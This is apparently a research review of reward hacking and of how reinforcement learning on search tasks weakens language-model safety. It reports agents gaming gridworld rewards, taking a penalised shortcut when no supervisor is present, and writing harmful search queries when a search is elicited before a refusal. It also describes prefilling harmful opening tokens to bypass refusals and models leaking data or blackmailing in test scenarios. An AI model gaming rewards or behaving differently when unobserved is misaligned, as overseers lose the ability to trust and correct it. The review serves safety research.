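"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Suppose the robot only chooses which rooms to clean. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is then unhackable, because a choice that scores higher on the proxy is never worse for the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, however, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth 1 to the owner instead of 2.

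Even the safe version fails once the robot can choose at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that can choose at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one gives every policy the same score. A policy's expected total reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward defines a direction of improvement. If the directions differ, some change in behaviour raises the expected total for one reward and lowers it for the other.

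The theorem applies to any set of policies that has volume in the space of all policies. A language model has far fewer weights than there are possible texts, so the policies it can represent have no volume in that space, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply. But hackable pairs are easy to find for search. Suppose one policy answers 40% of questions correctly with no harmful queries, and another answers 41% correctly with many. An exact-match reward ranks the second policy higher, but most people would rank it lower.

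Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite list of policies that differ in their behaviour, there is an unhackable proxy that is not trivial and differs from the true reward. They also stress that a hackable reward doesn't guarantee hacking. Hackability means only that a bad change is possible, and training may never produce one.

### Proxies that stop working under optimisation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, observe that designers choose proxies that seem to work for ordinary behaviour. They therefore require the proxy and the true reward to be positively correlated over the situations and actions that occur under a base policy, such as the model before training. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*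 (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

One of the tests Laidlaw's group used is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars drive among human drivers. The true goal is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two agree well for normal driving. But when the group optimised average speed, the automated cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380.

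Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound on how bad the result can be. Writing $\rho$ for the correlation, $\tilde R$ for the proxy, $R$ for the true reward and $\sigma$ for their standard deviations under the base policy,

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{base}},R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{base}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

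Here $\chi^2$ measures how much the situations and actions under the new policy differ from those under the base policy. It grows much faster than the KL divergence when the new policy does things that the base policy almost never did. If the gain in the proxy exceeds the square-root term, the true reward must have improved; otherwise, the theorem doesn't determine whether it rose or fell. Using the bound also requires an estimate of $\rho$, which depends on the true reward that the designer couldn't write down.

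The usual KL penalty compares action probabilities, so it can miss small changes that build up over many steps. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, and the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. With the best settings, a KL penalty on actions left the true reward at about −73,400, no better than the base policy's −72,600. A $\chi^2$ penalty on the situations reached and the actions taken raised it to −47,600.

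The two kinds of comparison are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to diverge when models use tools. A search agent that changes one word in a query can receive different passages, which influence everything it writes afterwards. Such changes can build up only to a limited extent over four actions, but much further when an agent works on software for hours.

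It is unclear whether search training counts as reward hacking under this definition. A correct answer to an ordinary question is mostly what people want, so the required correlation probably exists on the training questions. Whether the other condition holds depends on how heavily the true reward weighs harm. If a trained agent answers ten more questions correctly out of every hundred but also makes one more harmful query, its true reward is lower than its starting model's only if that query outweighs ten correct answers.

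### Side effects and penalties on impact

Amodei and colleagues trace side effects, such as a cleaning robot breaking a vase, to an objective that covers one part of a large environment and so is indifferent to the rest. If the robot's reward also falls the longer it takes, the quicker route through the vase scores higher, and training favours breaking it. If time doesn't affect the reward, training neither encourages nor discourages breaking the vase, and whether it happens depends on the robot's existing habits.

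A designer can't list in advance everything an agent might damage, so researchers have looked for a general penalty on changing the world. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell summarise several proposals, including Armstrong and Levinstein's 2017 suggestion that the penalty should depend on how different the world is from what it would have been without the agent. Others proposed learning a penalty from demonstrations. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect these ideas to remain hard to implement reliably, because the agent has to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

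In text and search, the size of a change is also a poor guide to whether it is harmful. A query about how to make sarin does not change the search engine's index, so a penalty on changes to the index would be zero. If the penalty also counts changes in what the user knows, it will penalise every useful answer. Telling a user where Britney Spears was born and telling them how to launder money both add a few sentences to what they have read. To distinguish the two, the designer has to judge the content, which turns the penalty into a harm term.

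Impact penalties suit coding agents better in some respects because software can count the files an agent deleted or the settings it changed. Someone still has to decide which changes the task required.

### Language models in the AI Safety Gridworlds

The AI Safety Gridworlds (Leike et al., 2017) are small games that separate the reward an agent observes from a hidden score for what the designer wanted. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts them to text. The model receives a grid of symbols, learns which symbol represents it, and chooses to move up, down, left or right. The prompt doesn't explain the goal, the reward or what counts as safe. An episode lasts at most 50 moves.

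They first tested four existing models on all nine games without further training. One of these, Sokoban, tests for side effects. The agent must push a box out of its way to reach a goal, and should avoid pushing it somewhere from which it can't be moved back. The observed reward exceeded the hidden score for every model:

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.4 | 28.5 |
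| GPT-5-mini | 41.2 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 42.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 32.3 | 22.8 |

Çağatan and Zhao attach little importance to these gaps, which are smaller than in some other games. Still, the gaps suggest that all four models often moved the box irreversibly. Çağatan and Zhao didn't train any model on Sokoban, so their results can't show whether optimisation makes side effects worse.

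In their training experiments, Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, with four attempts per group and a KL coefficient of 0.01. They trained on four games, including two in which the observed reward differs from the hidden score.

Boat Race tests for reward gaming. The agent is meant to complete laps of a track, but it is rewarded for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. All the trained models learned to step back and forth over one arrow. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden score near 0.

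Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which had no training on the game, completed laps and earned an observed reward of 24.1 and a hidden reward of 48.4. Proper laps earned slightly more than the exploit even on the observed reward, which was the one used in training. With $\beta = 0.01$, a two-point advantage would overwhelmingly favour laps at the KL optimum. The smaller models didn't learn to complete laps because they found the exploit immediately and never sampled a policy that completed them, so GRPO had nothing better to reinforce.

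Rewarding a step towards a goal, as the arrows do, can also stop an agent from pursuing the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which even a small reward for an intermediate state leads the policy that earns the most reward to stay in that state. *R1-Searcher* also rewards a means by giving a bonus for searching, but an agent can collect the bonus only once per attempt, so it has no incentive to repeat searches for more bonuses.

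In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The hidden score always counts the penalty, so taking the shortcut when the supervisor is absent is unwanted behaviour that raises the observed reward. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model still took the shortcut when the supervisor was absent, and it had an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25.

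Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies, including credit for individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, and a longer record of past moves, but none removed the problem. A small bonus for randomness did not help, and a larger one made the models incoherent.

Their results support their conclusion that training widens the gap between observed and hidden performance, but their baselines contradict their claim that training fails to improve the hidden score. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model's hidden scores were about −63 in Absent Supervisor and −29 in Boat Race, and both rose substantially with training. Neither result would count as reward hacking under the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues if the untrained model is the base policy. The models became better at the games in general, but they improved much more on the reward than on the intended goal.

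### Harmless questions and harmful requests

All of this theory concerns situations that the agent meets during optimisation, so it doesn't explain how training on harmless questions could change a model's behaviour on harmful requests. Both terms of the KL objective, the expected reward and the penalty, are averages over the training questions. A request for help with money laundering affects neither term if it isn't among those questions. Two policies that behave identically on the training questions therefore get the same score, even if they respond differently to that request.

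The experimental evidence is mixed. Yang and colleagues found that training models to use search on ordinary questions made their queries less safe when a prompt pushed them to search before they could refuse. Cho and colleagues tested models on five sets of harmful prompts before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. Average harmfulness barely changed (−0.019 on a scale from 0 to 4), whereas training models to imitate worked solutions raised it by 0.828.

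That average combines models with and without instruction tuning. For the instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model, the rate of harmful answers on the largest test set rose from 9.9% to 15.7% after training on mathematics. Cho and colleagues prove that safety stays constant when safety is independent of success, but their proof applies to the best policy on the training prompts, and their safety tests used other prompts.

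The formula for $\pi^*$ treats each question separately, as if a model could change its answer to one without changing the others. But a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that improves a search about perfume can also change a search about money laundering. The reward alone doesn't determine whether that change makes the second search safer or more harmful.

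## Harmful searches and answers before and after training

In the most direct test of how search training affects responses to harmful requests, Yang and colleagues gave their search agents requests that a safe model should refuse. They compared the agents' responses with those of the instruction-tuned models the agents were trained from.

The first version of the study, from October 2025, covered two models trained with PPO: Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Meta's Llama-3.2 with 3 billion. The 2026 revision added GRPO and Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. In some tests the agents searched a local copy of Wikipedia from 2018, and in others they searched the web through Google. Each harmful request was a single sentence asking for help with something like financial crime, fake news or violence. The first version used 299 requests, and the revision used 1,170.

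An automated judge, a 7-billion-parameter model called Prometheus, scored how firmly each response refused and how harmless it was. It also gave each search a query-safety score, with lower scores for searches more likely to return information that could be used to do harm. Yang and colleagues converted the judge's scores from a 1–5 scale to a 0–100 scale, where 100 is the safest.

They checked the judge against human ratings of responses to 100 requests, which included 176 queries. The rank correlation was at least 0.82 for each of the three scores, where 1 would mean the judge and the humans ranked everything in the same order. The judge was a little lenient, with an average answer-safety score of 75.0 against the humans' 70.0. It tended to score harmful content too leniently when the language was neutral. It also sometimes counted a model's remark that a search had found nothing useful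 as a refusal, which could inflate the refusal scores of models that search repeatedly.

### Plain harmful requests

When the models received the harmful requests with no further manipulation, training made little difference to refusals or answers. These are the scores with local search:

| Model | Refusal | Answer safety | Query safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, instruction-tuned | 91.8 | 92.5 | not reported |
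| The same model after search training | 92.5 | 89.5 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 7B, search training without instruction tuning | 38.5 | 42.7 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3B, instruction-tuned | 96.2 | 96.9 | not reported |
| The same model after search training | 97.1 | 96.2 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3B, search training without instruction tuning | 31.0 | 39.9 | 4.8 |

With web search, Qwen's refusal score fell from 95.8 to 91.1 after training. But the instruction-tuned Qwen's score differed by 4 points between the local and web tests, so a drop of this size may be noise.

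The trained models also refused in much the same way as before. The instruction-tuned Qwen often declined a request and then offered something safer, such as the legal consequences of money laundering. After training, it still did this, but also searched for those consequences. Llama usually refused and stopped, and it made only 23 local searches across the 299 requests.

About 19% of Qwen's local queries were still harmful, scoring 2 or lower on the five-point scale. So were about half of Llama's, but Llama made only 23. In one example, the trained Qwen refused to help someone break into a bank's website, offered to discuss security testing instead, and then searched for attack techniques. A high refusal score therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's searches are harmless.

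### A search before the refusal

Yang and colleagues then got the model to search before it could write a refusal. With the two most effective methods, the trained Qwen's query score fell from 72.3 to 29.4 and 22.7, and Llama's fell from 41.3 to about 13. Qwen's first query also followed the wording of the request more closely, with text similarity rising from 0.62 to 0.86 out of a maximum of 1. Each of Qwen's first five queries scored lower on average than the corresponding query in the ordinary test, so the harm continued past the first search.

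The early search itself seems to matter. When Yang and colleagues disrupted the refusal without eliciting a search, Qwen's query score stayed at 60.0 or above.

Instruction-tuned models without search training also write harmful queries when a search comes first. The next table compares them with the trained models in that condition. The ranges cover the two most effective methods, with local search.

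| Model and score | Instruction-tuned | After search training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, refusal | 75.3 | 71.8–76.7 |
| Qwen 7B, answer safety | 74.8 | 65.4–73.1 |
| Qwen 7B, query safety | 37.0 | 22.7–29.4 |
| Llama 3B, refusal | 79.2 | 74.0–79.3 |
| Llama 3B, answer safety | 78.1 | 70.9–73.2 |
| Llama 3B, query safety | 22.5 | 12.6–13.5 |

The trained models' queries are clearly more harmful than the starting models', by about 8 to 14 points for Qwen and 9 to 10 for Llama. Their answers are somewhat more harmful, and their refusal scores are about the same or slightly lower. If the trained Qwen had written queries as safe as its starting model's, its score would still have dropped by 35 points when the search came first. Putting the search first therefore lowers the score more than training does, at least for Qwen.

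The comparison is also rougher than it looks in the table. The revision kept the trained models' scores from the first version, so the two columns may be based on different requests. Yang and colleagues trained each model with a single random seed, so their results can't show how much the harm varies between runs. Both model families changed in the same direction, which is some reassurance. Yang and colleagues report that the decline appears within 50 training steps, while the PPO runs in the first version lasted about 1,000 steps.

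### Why the headline percentages differ

In the abstract of the study's 2026 conference version, Yang and colleagues give maximum falls of 41.2% for refusal, 66.6% for answer safety and 82.4% for query safety. These figures come from the first version and are easy to misread. They express each drop as a share of the distance between two trained models, one that started with instruction tuning and one that started without it:

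$$\text{drop} = \frac{\text{trained model, ordinary} - \text{trained model, search first}}{\text{trained model, ordinary} - \text{trained without instruction tuning}}$$

On this measure, 100% would mean that the model had become as unsafe as one that had never been instruction-tuned. The same drops look smaller in points or as a share of the starting score:

| Qwen 7B | Ordinary | Search first | Points lost | Share of starting score | Share of the gap |
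|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, web | 91.1 | 71.2 | 19.9 | 21.8% | 41.2% |
| Answer safety, web | 91.0 | 62.1 | 28.9 | 31.8% | 66.6% |
| Query safety, web | 64.7 | 21.5 | 43.2 | 66.8% | 81.8% |
| Query safety, local | 72.3 | 22.7 | 49.6 | 68.6% | 80.5% |

The 81.8% is recalculated from the rounded scores and presumably corresponds to the published 82.4%. The revised paper's headline figure for query safety, 68.6%, is the local drop as a share of the starting score.

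The "refusal rate" isn't a rate either, because it averages a judge's scores instead of counting refusals. The fall from 91.1 to 71.2 is equivalent to about 4.6 to 3.8 on the original scale, where 4 means a strong refusal that may briefly acknowledge the topic. The first version's abstract reports larger falls of 60.0% for refusal and 82.5% for answer safety, which come from eliciting many searches in a row.

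All these percentages compare a trained model with itself under two conditions. The effect of training is the gap between the trained model and the same model before training, which for Qwen's query safety is the 8 to 14 points reported above.

### What the tool adds and what training adds

A search agent differs from an ordinary chatbot both in having a tool and in its training. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSearch*, measured the two effects separately. They started from instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5 models and tested each in three forms:

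- The plain model answered from memory.
- The untrained agent was the same model with a prompt that allowed up to three searches of Wikipedia.
- The trained agent had also had up to 300 steps of PPO on about 79,000 factual questions, with an exact-match reward and a small penalty for bad formatting.

The harmful requests included 313 from a test set called StrongREJECT and 919 from the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark (RRB). A judge model, GPT-OSS-20B, labelled each response safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses:

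| | StrongREJECT, 3B | StrongREJECT, 7B | RRB, 3B | RRB, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 31.3 | 14.3 | 29.8 | 16.2 |
| Untrained agent | 52.7 | 27.3 | 39.8 | 29.1 |
| Trained agent | 63.5 | 36.3 | 51.4 | 32.4 |
| Added by the tool | 21.4 | 13.0 | 10.0 | 12.9 |
| Added by training | 10.8 | 9.0 | 11.6 | 3.3 |

The tool added more harm than training in three of the four comparisons. The exception was the 3-billion-parameter model on RRB, where training added slightly more. "The tool" here includes the longer prompt that explains how to search, so its effect doesn't come only from the retrieved text.

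The measured contribution of training shrinks further with a more accurate judge. Zhan and colleagues compared judges with human safety labels on 192 responses. GPT-OSS-20B matched the human labels 89.1% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 matched them 94.3% of the time. When Claude judged the 7-billion-parameter agents, training raised the harmful rate by 5.2 points on StrongREJECT, from 35.4% to 40.6%, and by 2.5 points on RRB, from 32.0% to 34.5%. The untrained agent's results varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the RRB increase could be chance. Zhan and colleagues didn't use Claude to judge the plain model, so the estimate of the tool's contribution comes only from GPT-OSS-20B.

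Another test used 500 requests from WildTeaming, a collection of harmful requests disguised with role-play and similar devices. The plain 7-billion-parameter model already gave unsafe responses to 81.7% of these, which left little room for an increase. The rate was 83.9% for the untrained agent and 87.3% for the trained agent.

Training also made the agent search more often in response to harmful requests, and a larger share of its responses included an unsafe query. The trained 7-billion-parameter agent searched on 72.8% of RRB requests, 68.6% of StrongREJECT requests and 62.5% of WildTeaming requests. Searching itself earned no reward, so the tendency must have carried over from the factual questions.

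On StrongREJECT and RRB, responses were most often harmful when the agent had made an unsafe query, and least often when it hadn't searched. This correlation doesn't show that the searches caused the harm, because a model that is going to comply with a request is also more likely to search for what the user asked for.

Zhan and colleagues tested a fixed pipeline that gives better evidence about retrieval. It always searched for the user's exact request and gave the results to the untrained model. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the pipeline gave unsafe responses to 51.0% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 36.3% for the trained agent. Unlike the pipeline, the agent could decline to search, so some of its remaining safety probably came from not searching. Training that makes an agent search more would reduce that advantage.

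Zhan and colleagues found more harm after training even without eliciting an early search, whereas Yang and colleagues found almost no change under the same condition. The two groups used similar models, rewards and training questions, but their prompts and judges differed. Zhan's group told every system to support "ANY user instruction", which may weaken refusal from the start. They also instructed their judge to label a response unsafe when in doubt, while Yang's judge, Prometheus, gave partial credit on a five-point scale. Neither group tried the other's prompt, so the cause of the difference is unknown.

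### Retrieval without training

Several other studies have found that giving a model access to search weakens its refusals, even without further training. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. It compared each model on its own with three agents built on that model, one that searched Wikipedia and two that searched the web. Across two sets of harmful requests, the agent refused less often than the model alone in all 30 comparisons.

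The drop in refusals varied widely. On the first set, GPT-4o-mini refused 96% of requests by itself, 85% with Wikipedia, and 89% or 85% with the web, depending on the software that ran the agent. Qwen-2.5 with 3 billion parameters refused 96% by itself, 68% with Wikipedia, and 55% or 82% with the web, so the choice of agent software made a difference of 27 points.

Yu and colleagues' refusal figures for harmful requests only weakly support their conclusion that safety declines consistently as access widens from Wikipedia to the web. With the same agent software, agents with web access refused fewer requests than those with Wikipedia access in six of ten cases, more in three, and the same number in one.

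They also say that agents built on safety-trained models often behave less safely than "uncensored" models without search. An uncensored model is one whose refusals have been removed, here by editing its internal workings. Judged by refusals, the claim holds in many of the tests about social bias. But on the harmful requests, every agent refused at least slightly more often than the uncensored version of its model. On the first set, the uncensored small Qwen refused 6% of requests, while the agents built on the safety-trained small Qwen refused at least 55%.

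Yu and colleagues found that more accurate or deeper retrieval made little difference to safety, and they attribute the decline in safety to the presence of retrieved content. Their agents also had different instructions from the plain models, which could also have caused the decline. Two papers try to separate such causes. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, examine both what an agent retrieves and how it incorporates that content. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) measures the model's internal activity to investigate which part of an agent's context weakens refusal, which it describes as unclear.

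Comparing a search agent trained by reinforcement learning with an ordinary chatbot will therefore overstate the effect of training. A fair comparison gives the starting model the same tool, prompt and software.

### Imitating harmless agents

Developers also train agents to imitate recorded examples, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Two studies, neither of which used reinforcement learning, found that this can make agents less safe even when the examples are harmless.

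Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained three open models on ordinary examples of web browsing and, separately, of writing code. They then measured how often the resulting agents completed harmful tasks and how often they refused them:

| Model and domain | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, web | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
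| Llama-3.1 8B, code | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, web | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, code | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |

Completion of harmful tasks rose in every case, but part of this is greater competence, since an agent has to be able to operate a website before it can misuse it. This is clearest in Qwen's web results, where the model completed four times as many harmful tasks after training but also refused four times as many. The refusal rate is better evidence of a loss of safety, and it fell in four of the six cases. In two of those four, the model had refused at most 14% of harmful tasks before training.

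Hahm and colleagues also trained two commercial models on code through their developers' fine-tuning services. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 19.9% of harmful tasks before training and 3.2% after. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell only slightly, from 40.1% to 37.0%, but the share of harmful tasks it completed rose from 30.1% to 42.0%.

In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 invented records of agents using tools. The test placed the model in a fictional scenario where it could leak confidential information. The original model leaked in 4.6% of 1,000 trials. After training on records that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written to be harmless, it leaked in 15.5%. The rate was 11.0% after training on harmless records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for the same tasks, and 7.3% after training on ToolACE, a public set of tool-use examples.

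Dixit also trained on records of agents doing harmful things, such as shutting down another agent's process, and this raised the rate to 24.9%. Removing all the harmful actions from the records before training made almost no difference (24.6%). The source of the data thus mattered more than whether it contained visibly harmful steps.

These results come from a single version of the scenario, and the models didn't become worse on every test. In a related test, the original model used blackmail in 0.6% of trials. Training on ToolACE or on records written to be harmless from the start didn't raise that rate, but training on the records with the harmful actions removed raised it to 2.6%. No model showed scheming in a separate set of tests. Dixit built the records to resemble the trajectories that reinforcement learning produces, but doesn't claim the findings would hold for reinforcement learning.

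Results from supervised fine-tuning may not carry over unchanged to reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate text from another source, including its tone and habits. Reinforcement learning reinforces the model's own text, so the model has less opportunity to pick up another system's habits.

### Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Cho and colleagues, who found that harmfulness hardly changed on average after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. Their models used no tools, but the outcome rewards were similar to those used for search.

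Several of the models they tested started from the same instruction-tuned Qwen with 32 billion parameters, so reinforcement learning can be compared directly with imitation. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised that model's rate of harmful answers on the largest prompt set from 9.9% to 15.7%. Two models trained instead to imitate worked solutions gave harmful answers 27.5% and 50.3% of the time. The two methods used different data, so the method of training may not explain the whole difference.

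The near-zero average hides changes in both directions. The percentages below are for the same set of 1,000 prompts:

| Starting model | Before | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, instruction-tuned, trained on mathematics | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction-tuned, trained on code | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen 32B, instruction-tuned, trained on mathematics | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Qwen 7B specialised in mathematics, trained with GRPO | 62.6 | 52.6 |
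| Qwen 7B specialised in mathematics, trained with REINFORCE++ | 62.6 | 38.0 |

The largest improvements came from a mathematics model without instruction tuning, which rarely refused before training. All three instruction-tuned models became more harmful on these prompts, although the change after training on code was well within sampling error. On the four smaller prompt sets, the 32-billion-parameter model's harmful rate changed by at most 2.5 points, in no consistent direction.

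For instruction-tuned models, this kind of training reduces safety slightly on some prompts, and much less than imitation does, so Cho and colleagues' conclusion that it preserves safety is not quite accurate. The 2.8-point rise for the smaller model trained on mathematics is close to the 3.3 points that search training added on RRB in Zhan and colleagues' work, though the prompts and judges differ.

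The findings also fit those of Yang and colleagues, who saw little change in refusals when they gave the models plain harmful requests. The clearest harm from search training appeared in the queries, especially when a search came before a refusal. A model without tools makes no queries, so the tests that Cho and colleagues used couldn't have detected this harm.

### Larger agents

In their revision, Yang and colleagues tested larger search agents using GRPO and web search. When a search came first, the query score fell from 22.8 to 8.8 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen and from 51.0 to 31.5 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen. Their refusal scores fell from 94.5 to 77.0 and from 96.0 to 80.8, respectively.

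Larger models are therefore also vulnerable to early searches. But Yang and colleagues don't give scores for the instruction-tuned versions of these two models in the same condition, so the drops can't be attributed to training. The 14-billion-parameter model scored low even in the ordinary condition. It refused firmly but still wrote far more harmful queries than the 7-billion-parameter model, whose query score with web search was 64.7.

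In *SafeSearch*, the increase in unsafe responses from adding a search tool nearly disappeared in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The plain model gave unsafe responses to 8.8% of StrongREJECT requests and the untrained agent to 7.9%, while on RRB the rates were 10.5% and 11.8%. Zhan and colleagues lacked the resources to train an agent of this size. Size alone may not explain the result, since an 8-billion-parameter Mistral-NeMo model started out safer than this Qwen model, yet its rate of unsafe responses on StrongREJECT rose from 1.9% to 11.2% when it became a search agent.

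Deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, seem to be riskier. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) describes a request for help obtaining drugs illegally. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, refused and offered psychological support, but a research agent built on it wrote a practical report on deceiving a doctor into prescribing a drug. On StrongREJECT, research agents built on several models also gave more harmful responses than the same models alone. These comparisons measure the combined effect of all the differences between a research agent and a plain model, including tools, instructions and output length.

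The before-and-after comparisons of search training thus come only from models from 2024 with 3 or 7 billion parameters. The tests also omitted safeguards that a commercial service can add around a model, such as a filter that blocks harmful searches. Such a filter may help less than expected. When Zhan and colleagues skipped every search that their judge labelled unsafe, the trained 7-billion-parameter agent's harmful rate on StrongREJECT fell only from 36.3% to 31.1%.

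## Why training on harmless questions changes responses to harmful requests

Yang and colleagues found that search training barely changed refusals of plain harmful requests, but made queries more harmful when a search came before the refusal. Any explanation has to account for both results. The proposed causes concern how models word their queries, where in a response refusal happens, how the algorithm assigns credit, and what changes inside the network.

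### Copying the request into the query

An exact-match reward favours any query that finds the answer, and many factual questions work well as queries. A model may therefore learn to search for roughly what the user wrote. When the user asks for something harmful, the same habit produces a harmful query. Yang and colleagues suggest that training taught their models this shortcut.

An embedding model turned each request and the model's first query into vectors. Their similarity was the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. With local search, Qwen's average similarity rose from 0.62 in the ordinary condition to 0.86 when a search came first, and Llama's rose from 0.79 to 0.91.

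All four figures come from models that had already been through search training. These models copy more when they search before refusing, but finding out whether training increased the copying would require the same measurement on the starting models with a search first. The text before the query also differs between the two conditions. In the ordinary condition, Qwen has usually refused and proposed a safer topic before it searches, so its query follows the new topic. Llama's 0.79 comes from the few requests on which it chose to search.

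The models' query-safety scores suggest that copying began before search training, which seems to have strengthened it. The instruction-tuned Qwen scored only 37.0 when a search came first, although it had not been trained with rewards to search.

Copying is also a poor strategy for some of the training questions. One of Yang and colleagues' example questions is who won the 2018 presidential election in the country where a certain politician's party operates. The trained Qwen searched for the politician and his party, found that the country was Mexico, and then searched for the election. HotpotQA consists of questions like this, while most questions in Natural Questions can be answered from one page. If copying is the cause, a model trained only on Natural Questions should write more harmful queries than one trained only on HotpotQA.

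The trained Qwen also kept searching when its results were unhelpful. After a harmful query about a bank's website returned only general information, it wrote narrower queries about one of the techniques mentioned. That persistence earns reward on factual questions. By contrast, when Yang's group elicited ten searches in a row from Llama, its queries became safer after the first three to five, even though it wrote no reasoning between them.

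### Refusal in the first few words

Instruction tuning may have taught models to refuse mainly by changing how they begin a response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. The 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2 began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

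The opening words largely determine the rest. Llama-2 without safety training gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can therefore appear safe after learning little more than how to start. If $h_1$ is the first token of a harmful response $h$ and $h_{>1}$ is the rest, then

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\times\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

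Training can make a harmful response very unlikely by lowering only the probability that the model starts one. The model may still be likely to continue a harmful answer once it has begun. Qi et al. compared safety-trained models with versions without safety training and found that, on harmful answers, the KL divergence between them was much larger over the first few tokens than later. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model's rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to 42.1%.

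Training the same model on examples that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal reduced the rate under the same test to 2.8%. This is good causal evidence that the depth of safety training matters, at least for that model.

In another of their experiments, training the Llama-2 chat model to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they penalised changes to the first five tokens of the summaries much more strongly than later changes, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. The penalty applied only to harmless examples but preserved refusals of harmful requests, so changes in how the model began its summaries must have carried over to how it began its responses to those requests. The effect varies by model, and Gemma's rate hardly changed even without the penalty.

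Hahm and colleagues found a similar shift in agents trained to imitate harmless web tasks. Before training, Llama-3.1 began every refusal of their harmful web tasks with "I cannot". After training, its most probable opening words started the task. Making the trained agent begin with "I can't" raised its refusal rate from 0% to 100% on harmful web tasks, but only from 2.6% to 11.1% on harmful coding tasks. It also halved the agent's success on harmless web tasks.

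By contrast, Yang and colleagues found that models trained to search still opened with a refusal in almost all ordinary tests. They argue that a search placed at the start of the response takes the place of the refusal, and the model then continues from a harmful query and its results.

They tested this by putting a short refusal in front of the elicited search. If order were the whole explanation, the queries should have become much safer:

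| Query safety, local search | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Search first | 29.4 | 12.6 |
| Short refusal, then search | 46.0 | 12.8 |
| Ordinary condition | 72.3 | 41.3 |

The refusal recovered less than half of Qwen's loss and almost none of Llama's. Yang's group suggest that a longer refusal helps because it lets the model propose a safer topic, which the query can then follow. The ordinary condition also differs in that the model decides for itself whether to search.

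Order also can't explain the gap between trained and untrained models, because both faced the same order. It could contribute indirectly if training made models more likely to search before refusing. Zhan and colleagues found that their trained agents searched more often in response to harmful requests.

### Later work on shallow alignment

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) suggest why safety training mostly affects the opening words of a response. Once a refusal has begun, even a model without safety training can predict much of what follows. A token that the model already gives probability $p$ produces a training signal proportional to $1-p$, so predictable tokens change the model little. Their proof assumes that later tokens become almost certain. In the two Llama models they measured, the probabilities levelled off at around 0.5,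 so the real effect is weaker than in the proof.

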